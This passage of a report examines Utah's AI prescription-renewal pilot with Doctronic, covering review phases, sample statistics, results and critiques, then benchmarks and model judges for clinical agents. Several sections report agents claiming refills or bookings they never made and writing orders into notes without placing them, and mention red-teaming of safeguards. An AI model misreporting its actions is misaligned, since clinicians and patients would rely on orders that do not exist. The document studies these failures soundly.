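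Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare wrote that the company would sample 10 percent of cases in that phase, while the signed protocol requires physicians to review every case. The state's April description, in which clinicians review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, was closer to the protocol.

The pilot was probably still in phase one when its first term ended in October 2026. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was in that phase, and the state's later description of the new rule mentions no group that has advanced. The state said the Office would have to decide whether the pilot continued beyond October. It is unclear whether the Office has done so, but on November 19 Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

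The contract also does not specify what rate of concordance between the AI and physicians would justify moving past phase one. It lists what Doctronic must measure in that phase, including concordance, the share of requests the AI approves and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The Office therefore has a great deal of discretion over whether the pilot advances.

### What 250 clean reviews can show

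Suppose a share *p* of the AI's renewals is seriously wrong. If physicians review *n* renewals, the chance that they find no serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest serious error rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none, which is about 3 divided by *n*.

| Reviews without a serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Wrong renewals per 10,000 at that rate |
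|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | about 1,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | about 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The first row shows why the change to medication groups matters. Under the old rule, 250 prescriptions spread evenly over nine classes would have meant about 28 per class. Phase one could then have ended without a serious error even if one in ten blood thinner renewals was dangerous.

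Finding no serious errors in phase one would rule out a very bad system, but the serious error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, which is high for a service that might one day handle thousands of renewals a month. Finding none in phases one and two together would lower that limit to about 0.24 percent, or about one in 400.

These limits assume that the reviewing physicians recognize every serious error. If they recognize only 60 percent, the limit rises to about 2 percent after 250 reviews and about 0.4 percent after 1,250. Physicians may be unable to recognize some errors. For example, if neither the patient nor the pharmacy database shows that a hospital stopped a drug, a physician who reads only what the AI gathered will also approve the renewal.

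The calculation also depends on the AI staying the same. Doctronic promises in its protocol to update its guidelines and safety settings regularly, but the contract has no rule that restarts the count after an update. If the AI changed substantially at renewal 1,300, the first 1,250 reviews would be evidence about an older version.

In phase three, sampling can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the service handles 10,000 renewals a month and 0.1 percent, or ten, are seriously wrong. A 5 percent sample, or 500 renewals, has about a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of including none of the errors. A 10 percent sample lowers that chance to about 37 percent.

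The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most about 67 a month, so a 10 percent sample would give physicians only six or seven to review each month. If they found no serious errors in a year's sample of about 80 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3.7 percent. While volume is low, a minimum number of reviews per month would help more than a percentage.

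### What patients and pharmacists are told

Once a patient asks for a renewal, Doctronic has to disclose four things before the conversation continues:

- the company's name and contact details
- that the patient is dealing with generative AI
- exactly how the company will use and share their information, including the conversation
- that they can complain to the Office, with a phone number or web address for doing so

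Patients must acknowledge these disclosures before using the service. Under the protocol, they also receive notice of the pilot, consent to take part and can ask for a physician's review at any point. The required disclosures do not cover whether a physician will read the request before the prescription goes out, which may be what a patient most wants to know. Whether a physician does so would also change when a medication group moves to phase two.

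Pharmacists see a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated. They can send any such renewal back to a Doctronic physician, and the company must give them a direct way to do so. This check is useful, especially at a pharmacy that knows the patient, but it depends on a busy pharmacist noticing a problem in a prescription that looks ordinary.

The prescription also carries a physician's name, even when no physician has read the case. According to the state's FAQ, this puts an accountable practitioner behind every order, and the licensing standards for those practitioners are unchanged. However, the contract protects a named prescriber from discipline by the Division when being named is their only involvement. A patient could still sue. But a pharmacist who sees the name may reasonably assume that the physician's license is at stake, and in phases two and three it mostly would not be.

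### Results from the first nine months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91 percent of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 percent.

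Doctronic's publicly cited figure of 97 percent agreement includes reviews by a second physician. According to Fierce Healthcare, this physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either physician approved it. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of those cases.

This method can only raise the agreement rate. A second physician who reviewed the undisputed 91 percent might also have wanted a laboratory result for some of those patients, but the 97 percent figure does not account for that. The 91 percent figure better reflects a single reviewer's judgment, though it too comes from physicians who work for Doctronic and who judged the renewals from information its AI had gathered.

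The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical licensing board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This would be reassuring if two physicians had independently decided the same randomly selected cases. Second reviews of disputed cases cannot support the comparison, because physicians are most likely to differ on those cases.

Physicians considered 31 percent of the AI's escalations overly cautious, or about 9 percent of all cases. Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. The Office welcomed the caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. That seems right, because physicians agreed with the other 69 percent of escalations, and with looser settings the AI could also approve some of those renewals.

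On October 22, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and KUER, a public radio station, published more detailed figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. That is about a quarter at most, far below the 72 percent in the state's results. The two figures probably measure different things. Many requests may have ended before the AI made a decision, for example because the patient failed the identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list.

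In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI because of a safety concern. If those 13 were among about 600 reviewed renewals, the rate was roughly 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 3.7 percent. The number reviewed may be somewhat larger than 600, since physicians presumably refused some renewals that the AI had recommended.

These 13 cases are the best available evidence of what prior approval contributes. In phase two, prescriptions like these would have reached a pharmacy before either physician read them. In phase three, if the rate stayed the same, about 200 of every 10,000 renewals would raise such a concern, and a 10 percent sample would miss about 180 of them. Not all would cause harm, and in the spring the state reported that the disagreements up to then carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Doctronic may also have corrected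 some of the causes since.

Doctronic reports no adverse events, but in phase one that result reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians who review its decisions. It also depends on whether anyone looks for harm. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but the contract does not require it to contact patients after a renewal. A patient who ends up in an emergency room after a $4 online renewal may never think to tell the company.

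The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after the launch, reports that a third-party "red team" found possible vulnerabilities when it tried to make the system misbehave. The Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and cited hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. At that point it had only anecdotal evidence of benefit, about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists. It planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

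Utah has begun to check Doctronic's figures. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state is using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. The volunteers would help most by deciding a random set of cases without seeing the AI's answer, including cases that Doctronic's own physicians approved without hesitation.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after the service was live. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board, and had presented renewals as a chance for the board to learn and develop policy.

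On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the Office a letter recommending that it suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. The 11 of 14 board members who signed argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Without this, they wrote, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also wanted medical professionals to review such proposals before implementation. A July Associated Press story dated the letter to March, but the letter is dated April 20. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, had discussed the pilot at a board meeting in March.

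The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of the Division wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The Associated Press reported that the pilot's five-member oversight board included no doctors. Both can be true, because outside experts can advise on a program without running it. The officials also reminded the board that its role is advisory and complained that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

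Their main reason for refusing was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. That addressed the demand for an immediate halt but not the objection to automatic renewal, since the plan is for physicians to stop reviewing each renewal. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, and wrote that concordance rates alone do not show that a tool is safe for independent use.

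Relations have since improved. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office, and the state has asked the board to help assess the current pilots and about 40 new proposals. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) also invited health professionals to join a roster for reviewing proposals.

### The May memorandum: records, liability and riskier drugs

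On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to critics who wanted the AI to have access to patients' EHRs. The office considered three options, ranging from no change to letting Doctronic renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's EHR or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.

The Office recommended the middle option, in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their record or book the free appointment, and ask those who declined both for a reason. It thought a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help, such as those without a regular doctor. The reasons patients gave would also show what prevents records from moving between providers.

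This recommendation depends on the claim that the drug list excludes medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. That claim is hard to reconcile with the laboratory condition that the same memorandum proposed for blood thinners. The condition would also cover clopidogrel, which prevents clots by another mechanism. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

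The Office also listed tests that make a full record valuable, including kidney function for metformin, liver enzymes for statins and thyroid tests. Doctronic's list includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The Office may have been thinking of drugs such as warfarin and lithium, whose doses depend on frequent blood tests and which are not on the list. But for many drugs that are on the list, a missing result could change the decision. The case for optional record access is therefore weaker than the memorandum suggests, and access to results can hardly be optional for drugs with a laboratory condition.

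Other proposals covered more than laboratory tests. The AI would ask patients on blood thinners or clopidogrel about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and would refer the case to a physician if they answered yes to any question. It could not renew a short, tapering course of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that. Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, would come off the list.

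The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed malpractice liability, denied any doctor-patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Because each renewal cost $4, most patients harmed by a prescription could have claimed no more than $200. The Office wanted these limits removed for renewals under the pilot.

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital from the drug list. Butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets, was a poor fit for a list of drugs with low abuse potential. The state also says that participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Its public list of changes to the Doctronic contract includes the two removals and the new rule for medication groups, but not the laboratory conditions. The presentation to the licensing board listed improved requirements for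 records and continuity of care but gave no details.

### Published critiques

Michelle Mello's commentary in *JAMA Health Forum* was an early critique. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary, her main complaints were that the public knew little about how well the system performed and that there was no plan for an independent evaluation after launch. The state has since partly addressed both by publishing the five-month results and beginning an outside review. It also listed Mello among its healthcare AI advisers.

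Her warning about "scope creep" is harder to answer. Once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it first received. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello said that most of the roughly 190 drugs were low risk and that courts had not yet decided who is liable for errors like these. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs. Pavelle mentioned adding GLP-1 medicines, used for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe.

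Legal scholars have focused on how far the pilot should extend. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen wanted clinicians to remain in the loop because patients' health changes. According to the analysis described in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, there may be benefits in carefully defined settings, especially if patients take their medicines more reliably, but there are risks for some kinds of medicine. The institute writes that direct human oversight ends after 250 cases, but omits the 1,000 retrospective reviews.

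Writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi made the most specific technical objection. Nonalgorithmic reports that they found no evidence in public documents that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. This is a serious weakness in the staged design because more reviews would not correct it if the reviewers lack the same data. A medication group could then pass phase one with its most dangerous errors undetected.

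They also examined who would be responsible for a wrong renewal. In an ordinary practice, a named clinician with a license and an insurer is responsible. In the pilot, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. They reported that those terms still denied a doctor-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration nearly four months after the Office had proposed removing the first two provisions. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the contract preserves patients' legal remedies, but patients may find those remedies difficult to use.

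Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that is not human. In *Health Affairs*, he called for a licensing framework with common standards for when such systems are ready to practice. Utah has instead negotiated standards contract by contract, and those standards vary considerably across its newer pilots.

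### Newer pilots and outside evaluators

Utah had already approved a second renewal service, Legion Health, for some psychiatric drugs. In October it added three more pilots: Nolla Health for initial acne prescriptions, August AI for prescription renewals, and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

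Nolla's AI diagnoses a condition and starts a treatment, which the state did not allow Doctronic's AI to do. Mello predicted that one approval would lead to a much larger presence of AI, and that came true within a year, although the state vetted each pilot separately. Nolla may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, for mild to moderate acne in adults. Its system must block or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and it may not prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects.

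| Pilot | Review before sending | Review afterward | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group | All of the next 1,000, then 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed contract |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | All of the next 1,000, then a monthly random sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | Every prescription, by two independent physicians | Weekly, then at least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

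The Utah Department of Commerce's figures allow Legion at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests. A system with a true agreement rate of 97 percent, the most favorable figure for Doctronic, would have only about a 13 percent chance of passing. Doctronic's 91 percent would clearly fail. The tasks differ, but it is difficult to see why Doctronic should have the vaguer standard when its list of drugs is broader.

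High agreement thresholds also give a company's own physicians a reason not to object to its AI, because the company's progress depends on how often they agree with it. In a percentage, a request for one more blood test counts the same as a missed sign of suicidal thinking. The rule that Nolla's system may not miss any hard stop is better in this respect because it targets the dangerous errors directly.

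That rule is meaningful only if there are enough relevant cases. If one acne patient in 20 should trigger a hard stop, a group of 300 would include only about 15 such patients. A system that handled all 15 correctly could still miss up to 18 percent of these cases in the long run.

The state has also tightened its response to harm. In the acne and physical therapy pilots, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. Doctronic's signed contract sets no deadline for reporting an adverse outcome and does not automatically return the system to an earlier phase, although the Office can end the pilot at any time.

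Outside evaluators are the other main addition. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported their introduction on October 5. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back. Under the state's rules, auditing firms and academic health organizations examine de-identified decision logs and try to break the systems' safeguards. In the acne pilot, they could test the software on hundreds of invented patients who should trigger a hard stop, without waiting for real ones.

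## Testing agents on simulated patients and records

Researchers and companies test agents on invented patients, in software that imitates a clinic. Older tests of medical AI mostly consist of exam questions, which supply the relevant facts and require one answer. A model can therefore score well without finding a laboratory result, questioning a reluctant patient or sending an order. *PhysicianBench* cites AgentClinic, a 2024 test in which models had to obtain the facts by talking to a simulated patient. The models' diagnostic accuracy fell to as little as a tenth of their accuracy on static questions.

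### How a simulated clinic works

To test the lisinopril renewal, a team could write a record for an invented patient whose latest potassium result is too high for the drug to be safe. The team would then give the agent tools for reading the record, sending a prescription and messaging a clinician. The tools would behave like those in a real clinic, but no pharmacy would receive the prescription.

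A second language model plays the patient, with instructions that she began taking a potassium supplement last month and will mention it only if the agent asks about supplements. The agent sees only her record and her message asking for more tablets.

When the conversation ends, a program inspects the record. The agent passes if it has not ordered lisinopril and has handed the case to a clinician. The program ignores what the agent told the patient, because agents sometimes report actions they never carried out. The team can also read the log of tool calls to check whether the agent escalated the case without opening the potassium result.

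### MedAgentBench and short orders

MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, was the first test of agents on clinical tasks in a record system that uses the FHIR standard. It contains the records of 100 patients and 300 clinician-written tasks of ten types. Some tasks only require looking up a value. In a harder one, the agent checks a potassium level and, if it is low, orders a replacement dose and a repeat test for the next morning.

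MedAgentBench gives the agent one attempt at each task and scores it by the share of tasks it completes correctly. For orders, the benchmark checks what the agent tried to do, but not whether the record changed, which *PhysicianBench* identifies as a weakness.

In the first published results, the best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67 percent of the tasks. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues later reached 91 percent with GPT-4.1 in *MedAgentBench v2* by giving it clearer instructions, a calculator and tools that formatted its requests correctly. When they added notes on tasks the agent had failed, together with the correct answers, it completed 98 percent of other tasks of the same types.

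Some of those notes explained what the test's designers had meant. In one task, the agent must order a new HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, if the last result is more than a year old. The instructions do not cover patients who have never had the test. The agent's answers varied until it received a note to treat a missing result as an old one. A clinic could usefully give an agent such notes about its own rules, but they make the score a poor guide to how the agent would perform on unfamiliar tasks. Each task has about 30 versions, so one misunderstanding can lower an agent's score by up to ten percentage points.

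In July 2026, *Cura 1T* reported MedAgentBench scores of 93.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 89.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 94.0 percent for its own medical model. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so the top two models differ by about one task. The medical model had also trained on artificial examples of the same kinds of orders. The 2025 tests used a different setup, so the improvement since then can only be estimated roughly. Still, current models can clearly handle most short, well-specified orders, and their scores are now too close to the maximum for MedAgentBench to be of much use in comparing them.

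### Longer tasks in health records

*PhysicianBench*, also from Stanford, contains 100 longer tasks adapted from real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for written advice. Each task requires an average of 27 tool calls. The agents work on de-identified, slightly altered copies of real patient records. Programs check the orders in the final record, and a language model grades the reasoning and notes that programs cannot easily check.

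The best agent, using GPT-5.5, completed 46.3 percent of the tasks on a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7 percent. Each task has between six and seven checkpoints on average, and the agent has to pass all of them, so it can fail more than half the tasks while passing most checkpoints. If the checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 89 percent of them would complete only about 46 percent of tasks. Outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent omitted a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

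Reasoning accounted for 42.5 percent of the checkpoints GPT-5.5 failed, and carrying out actions for 19.4 percent. The most common action failure was writing the correct order in the note but never creating it in the record. A physician who reads the note could easily assume that the test has been ordered.

*HealthAgentBench* (2026) covers clinical data work, such as analyzing images and records, but not conversations with patients. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 of its 75 tasks (57.3 percent), and GPT-6 Astra completed 38 (50.7 percent). The benchmark excludes any category in which every agent passed every task, so its scores are useful for comparing models but do not show that Claude Opus 5.5 would fail at 43 percent of a hospital's ordinary data work.

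### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so an agent that handles a case correctly once may get it wrong the next time. If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of independent attempts at a task, it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row.

Researchers report results from repeated attempts as pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, or pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. For an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 is 99.999 percent and pass^5 is 59 percent. A high pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can run five versions of some code and keep the one that works, but much less useful to a clinic, which sends one prescription per request and usually has no quick way to tell which of five decisions was right.

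The 59 percent also assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average is still 90 percent, but its pass^5 is also 90 percent. A clinic would much prefer this agent, because staff could find out which requests it gets wrong and send them to a physician. They couldn't do that in advance if failures occurred at random.

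Real agents show a mixture of the two patterns. On *PhysicianBench*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 28.0 percent of the tasks and at least once on 57.4 percent. It therefore failed all three runs on about 43 percent of the tasks and succeeded in only some runs on another 29 percent. A vendor's demonstration using a task from this last group could succeed or fail.

More capable models still show this inconsistency. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests general office and computer work rather than medicine, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3 percent of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts and 75.2 percent in all three. The older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8 and 70.8 percent. The newer model did better on both measures, but the gap between the two measures grew from 10.0 to 16.1 points.

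*TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests agents in online consultations, reports three text-only trials with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The standard deviations reported for these two models were at most three points. An overall score can remain that stable even if the agent succeeds with different patients each time, so a clinic should ask a vendor for results on each repeated case as well as the average.

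### PatientAgentBench and the patient's side of the conversation

In *MedAgentBench* and *PhysicianBench*, the agent receives written instructions and has no patient to question. *PatientAgentBench*, by Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon (2026), tests agents that both talk to patients and act for them.

To create each patient, a program randomly selected a medical condition, its severity, the reason for contact, and traits such as age, gender and personality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expanded these into a profile, with medicines, doses and remaining refills, and a short story about the patient's situation. It also generated fictional local clinics and doctors, and a program added two weeks of appointments. The researchers produced 1,200 cases this way. In 58 percent the patient had a health concern, and in 25 percent the request was about medicines. Two-thirds of the cases were complicated,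 usually because the patient had several conditions or took several medicines.

About 2 percent of the cases contained a contradiction, such as a child with a disease that occurs almost only in old age. The researchers kept these to see whether an agent would question the record.

The agent had 15 tools for handling appointments, prescriptions, remote consultations and changes to the patient's profile. Booking a slot made it unavailable, and each refill reduced the number remaining. The agent could read the patient's profile but had to learn through conversation why the patient had made contact. Conversations could run for up to 15 turns and averaged 6.5.

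Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and an average of 3 counted as a pass. Both were also among the ten models tested, so it is unclear how far to trust their grades.

Task completion measures whether the agent addressed the patient's request. Clinical safety covers whether it noticed dangerous drug combinations, escalated urgent symptoms, avoided giving a definitive diagnosis and kept to the facts in the record. An agent automatically gets the lowest safety score if it misses an emergency or invents patient data. Triage quality measures whether the agent asked enough questions and recommended the right level of care. If a patient with chest pain requests an appointment, an agent that books it immediately without asking how bad the pain is may complete the task but do badly on safety and triage.

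The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed on four of the six dimensions. Workflow accuracy means using the tools correctly, including confirming the details with the patient.

| Model | Task completion | Clinical safety | Workflow accuracy | Triage quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 86% |
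| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 91% | 89% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 93% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 80% | 73% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 79% | 72% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 56% | 58% | 32% |

A buyer can learn almost nothing about an agent's safety from its task completion score. Qwen3-Next-80B passed on completion in 93 percent of conversations but on safety in only 56 percent. An agent can also pass on completion without carrying out the task, because a score of 3 is enough to pass and only a score of 4 requires it to have carried out the task with a tool. The four strongest models averaged about 4.8, so they probably did carry out most tasks.

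The safety figures may also be inflated. When a conversation gave the agent little chance to show good or bad judgment, graders scored the conversation 4 by default, which counts as a pass. The share of safe conversations could therefore be lower than 98 or 99 percent among patients who were at risk.

Weaker and stronger agents alike usually recognized obvious emergencies. They had more trouble with routine requests from patients with complicated health, such as someone on several medicines who asked for a refill or a change of pharmacy, and often processed these requests without asking any clinical questions. This is worrying for prescription renewals because the request nearly always sounds routine, and the patient may have a dangerous symptom they have not connected with the drug.

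In the most common safety failure, the agent recognized suicidal thoughts but did not give the patient a crisis line number. The strongest models received very few of the lowest safety scores, and almost all of those were for this failure. Some Claude-based agents told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the scheduling tool had returned July 3. The weakest models sometimes claimed to have booked appointments or submitted refills without calling any tool.

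The patient's personality affected the results considerably. Skeptical, stoic and terse patients, who volunteered little, generally received worse triage. GPT-5.5's average triage score differed by 0.79 points on the five-point scale between the personalities it handled best and worst.

Vatanparvar and colleagues also improved the agent's triage without changing its model. When they added instructions for clinical screening based on each patient's risks, Claude Opus 4.8's average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36, though its workflow accuracy fell slightly, from 4.41 to 4.32. They chose the changes using results from the same benchmark, so the improvement might be smaller on a new test. For a renewal clinic, the lesson is to make a few clinical questions compulsory before every refill instead of leaving them to the model's judgment.

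### Test calls with clinicians as patients

People can also play the patient. Hippocratic AI sells a voice agent that phones patients, for example to follow up after treatment. The company ran its own study of 306,965 test conversations in which licensed clinicians played the patient.

In the study, the clinician on the call flagged possible errors, nurses reviewed the flagged conversations, and physicians settled the cases that needed a further opinion. The study measured how often the agent gave correct medical advice and how much harm its wrong advice could have caused. The company reported that the newest version tested gave correct advice more than 99 percent of the time.

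The later tiers could correct a false alarm but could not find an error that the first clinician had missed. Clinicians playing patients know which symptoms matter and can describe them precisely, which makes the agent's job easier, although they can also try to trick the agent in ways that ordinary patients would not think of. The company had a financial interest in the results, because it wanted to sell the product it was testing.

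Hippocratic AI has since reported results from more than 10 million real patient calls. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinical safety score of 99.9 percent for the system, which is again the company's own figure. If that score is the share of calls without a safety problem, about 10,000 calls had one.

The paper's breakdown of errors is more informative than the headline score. In the evaluation of real conversations, the main language model working alone made errors in 13.7 percent of appointment bookings. The full system, in which other models and programs check the main one, reduced this to 0.1 percent. Errors about medicines fell from 3.1 to 0.01 percent. Testing the main model alone would therefore have been a poor way to judge the product that patients used. A clinic could make the opposite mistake by buying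 a model because of another company's results and installing it without the same checks.

Real calls also revealed speech recognition errors, which text simulations cannot reveal. Mukherjee and colleagues write that many apparent reasoning errors began when the software got a detail wrong, such as the name of a medicine or a digit in a blood-pressure reading. Their speech recognition still had a 7.3 percent error rate on medical terms. An agent that does well in *PatientAgentBench*, where it receives every word correctly, could do worse over a bad phone line.

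### How far test scores apply to real patients

Simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones. In *PatientAgentBench*, 53 percent had a cooperative personality, meaning they were trusting, clear and patient. Each patient's personality stayed the same throughout the conversation, and the instructions discouraged all of them from leaving too early. Real patients become more anxious after bad news, lose interest or stop replying. Clinicians rated the realism of a sample of the conversations at 4.78 out of 5, although some patients used clinical jargon. The rating shows that individual conversations were believable, but not that difficult patients were as common as they are in a clinic.

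Artificial records are also tidier than real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each *PatientAgentBench* patient medicines that suited their condition, while a real chart may list a drug that a hospital stopped last week. The copied records in *PhysicianBench* keep more of these inconsistencies, but each agent works in an isolated system where nobody else changes the chart. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, faults such as stale data made agents fail many tasks they had solved when the faults were absent.

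Rare harms are difficult to find in an ordinary sample. If an agent makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,200 conversations has about an 11 percent chance of including at least one such error. A team can add invented patients with a particular danger, such as swollen lips in a patient taking lisinopril, but only for dangers that someone has thought of.

A benchmark can also understate how well an agent would perform in practice. Suppose an agent handles 99 percent of simple cases and 80 percent of complicated ones correctly. It would score about 86 percent on a test where two-thirds of the cases are complicated, but about 97 percent in a clinic where only a tenth are. A clinic should therefore ask for separate results for each kind of case and weight them by how often it sees each kind.

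Few researchers have studied agents in routine care, so there is very little evidence on how well simulated results predict an agent's performance with real patients. Fan and colleagues also found that researchers assessed accuracy more consistently than safety, reliability and effects on clinical work.

Doctronic's AI matched physicians' decisions less often in its Utah pilot than it had matched clinicians' treatment plans in the company's earlier urgent-care study. The drop shows why a clinic shouldn't use an agent's score on one task to decide how closely to supervise it on another. It doesn't show how much a score falls when an agent moves to real patients, because the tasks and measures differed.

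A silent trial on real renewal requests would give a clinic better evidence before launch. The clinic could compare the agent's decisions with its physicians' decisions, and compare the agent's error rate with the agent's score on simulated renewals.

Such a trial would test how well the agent reads records and makes decisions, but not how well it interviews patients, because the agent would have to rely on whatever the staff had asked. In *PatientAgentBench*, the strongest models' main weakness was that they didn't ask enough questions. To test interviewing on real patients, a clinic would have to let the agent talk to them while a physician still approved every prescription.

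## Using AI models to grade and monitor clinical agents

A clinic whose agent handles 10,000 patient conversations a month cannot review them all. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly a month's work for ten full-time clinicians. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that checking every reply before the patient receives it may not be feasible either, since no staff member is present in each conversation.

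Researchers and developers therefore use model judges, which are language models that grade another system's output against written criteria. Judges are fast and cost little to run. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge graded each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. It is harder to determine which errors a judge misses.

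### Grading answers to surgical patients

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM judge on real messages at Mayo Clinic. The clinic's virtual assistant, AIVA, answers questions before and after surgery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it.

The team began with written criteria. If a question concerned the patient's procedure, AIVA's answer had to be accurate, relevant, safe and supported by approved material. For other questions, AIVA had to decline or redirect the patient. Incomplete answers and unnecessary referrals to emergency services counted as errors. Two physicians then asked AIVA 132 practice questions. The team revised the judge's instructions where its labels differed from the physicians', then kept the instructions fixed.

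For each real exchange, the judge received the patient's question, AIVA's answer, the type of surgery and the relevant guidance. It returned a label with reasons, the guidance it relied on, the severity of any safety concern and a confidence rating. If an agent also sends prescriptions, its judge would also need the agent's log of tool calls. Two physicians labeled every exchange independently, and a third helped settle disagreements when needed.

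The physicians found 357 incorrect answers, 28 percent of the total. The judge flagged 322 of these and missed 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 correct answers, half of those 50 because they were not specific enough. AIVA and the judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge may have missed some of the 35 because the model makes the same mistakes when grading as when answering. The study did not test a different model as judge.

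A clinic also needs a rule for when a human should review a case. Collaco and colleagues suggest sending physicians the uncertain, disputed and potentially unsafe ones. For example, a suspected missed emergency could go to a nurse at once, and a vague answer could wait for a weekly review. The judge's confidence rating is a poor basis for such a rule. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, asked judges for the probability that an agent's actions were unsafe, and many gave high probabilities for actions they had just passed as safe.

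### HealthBench and its physician-written criteria

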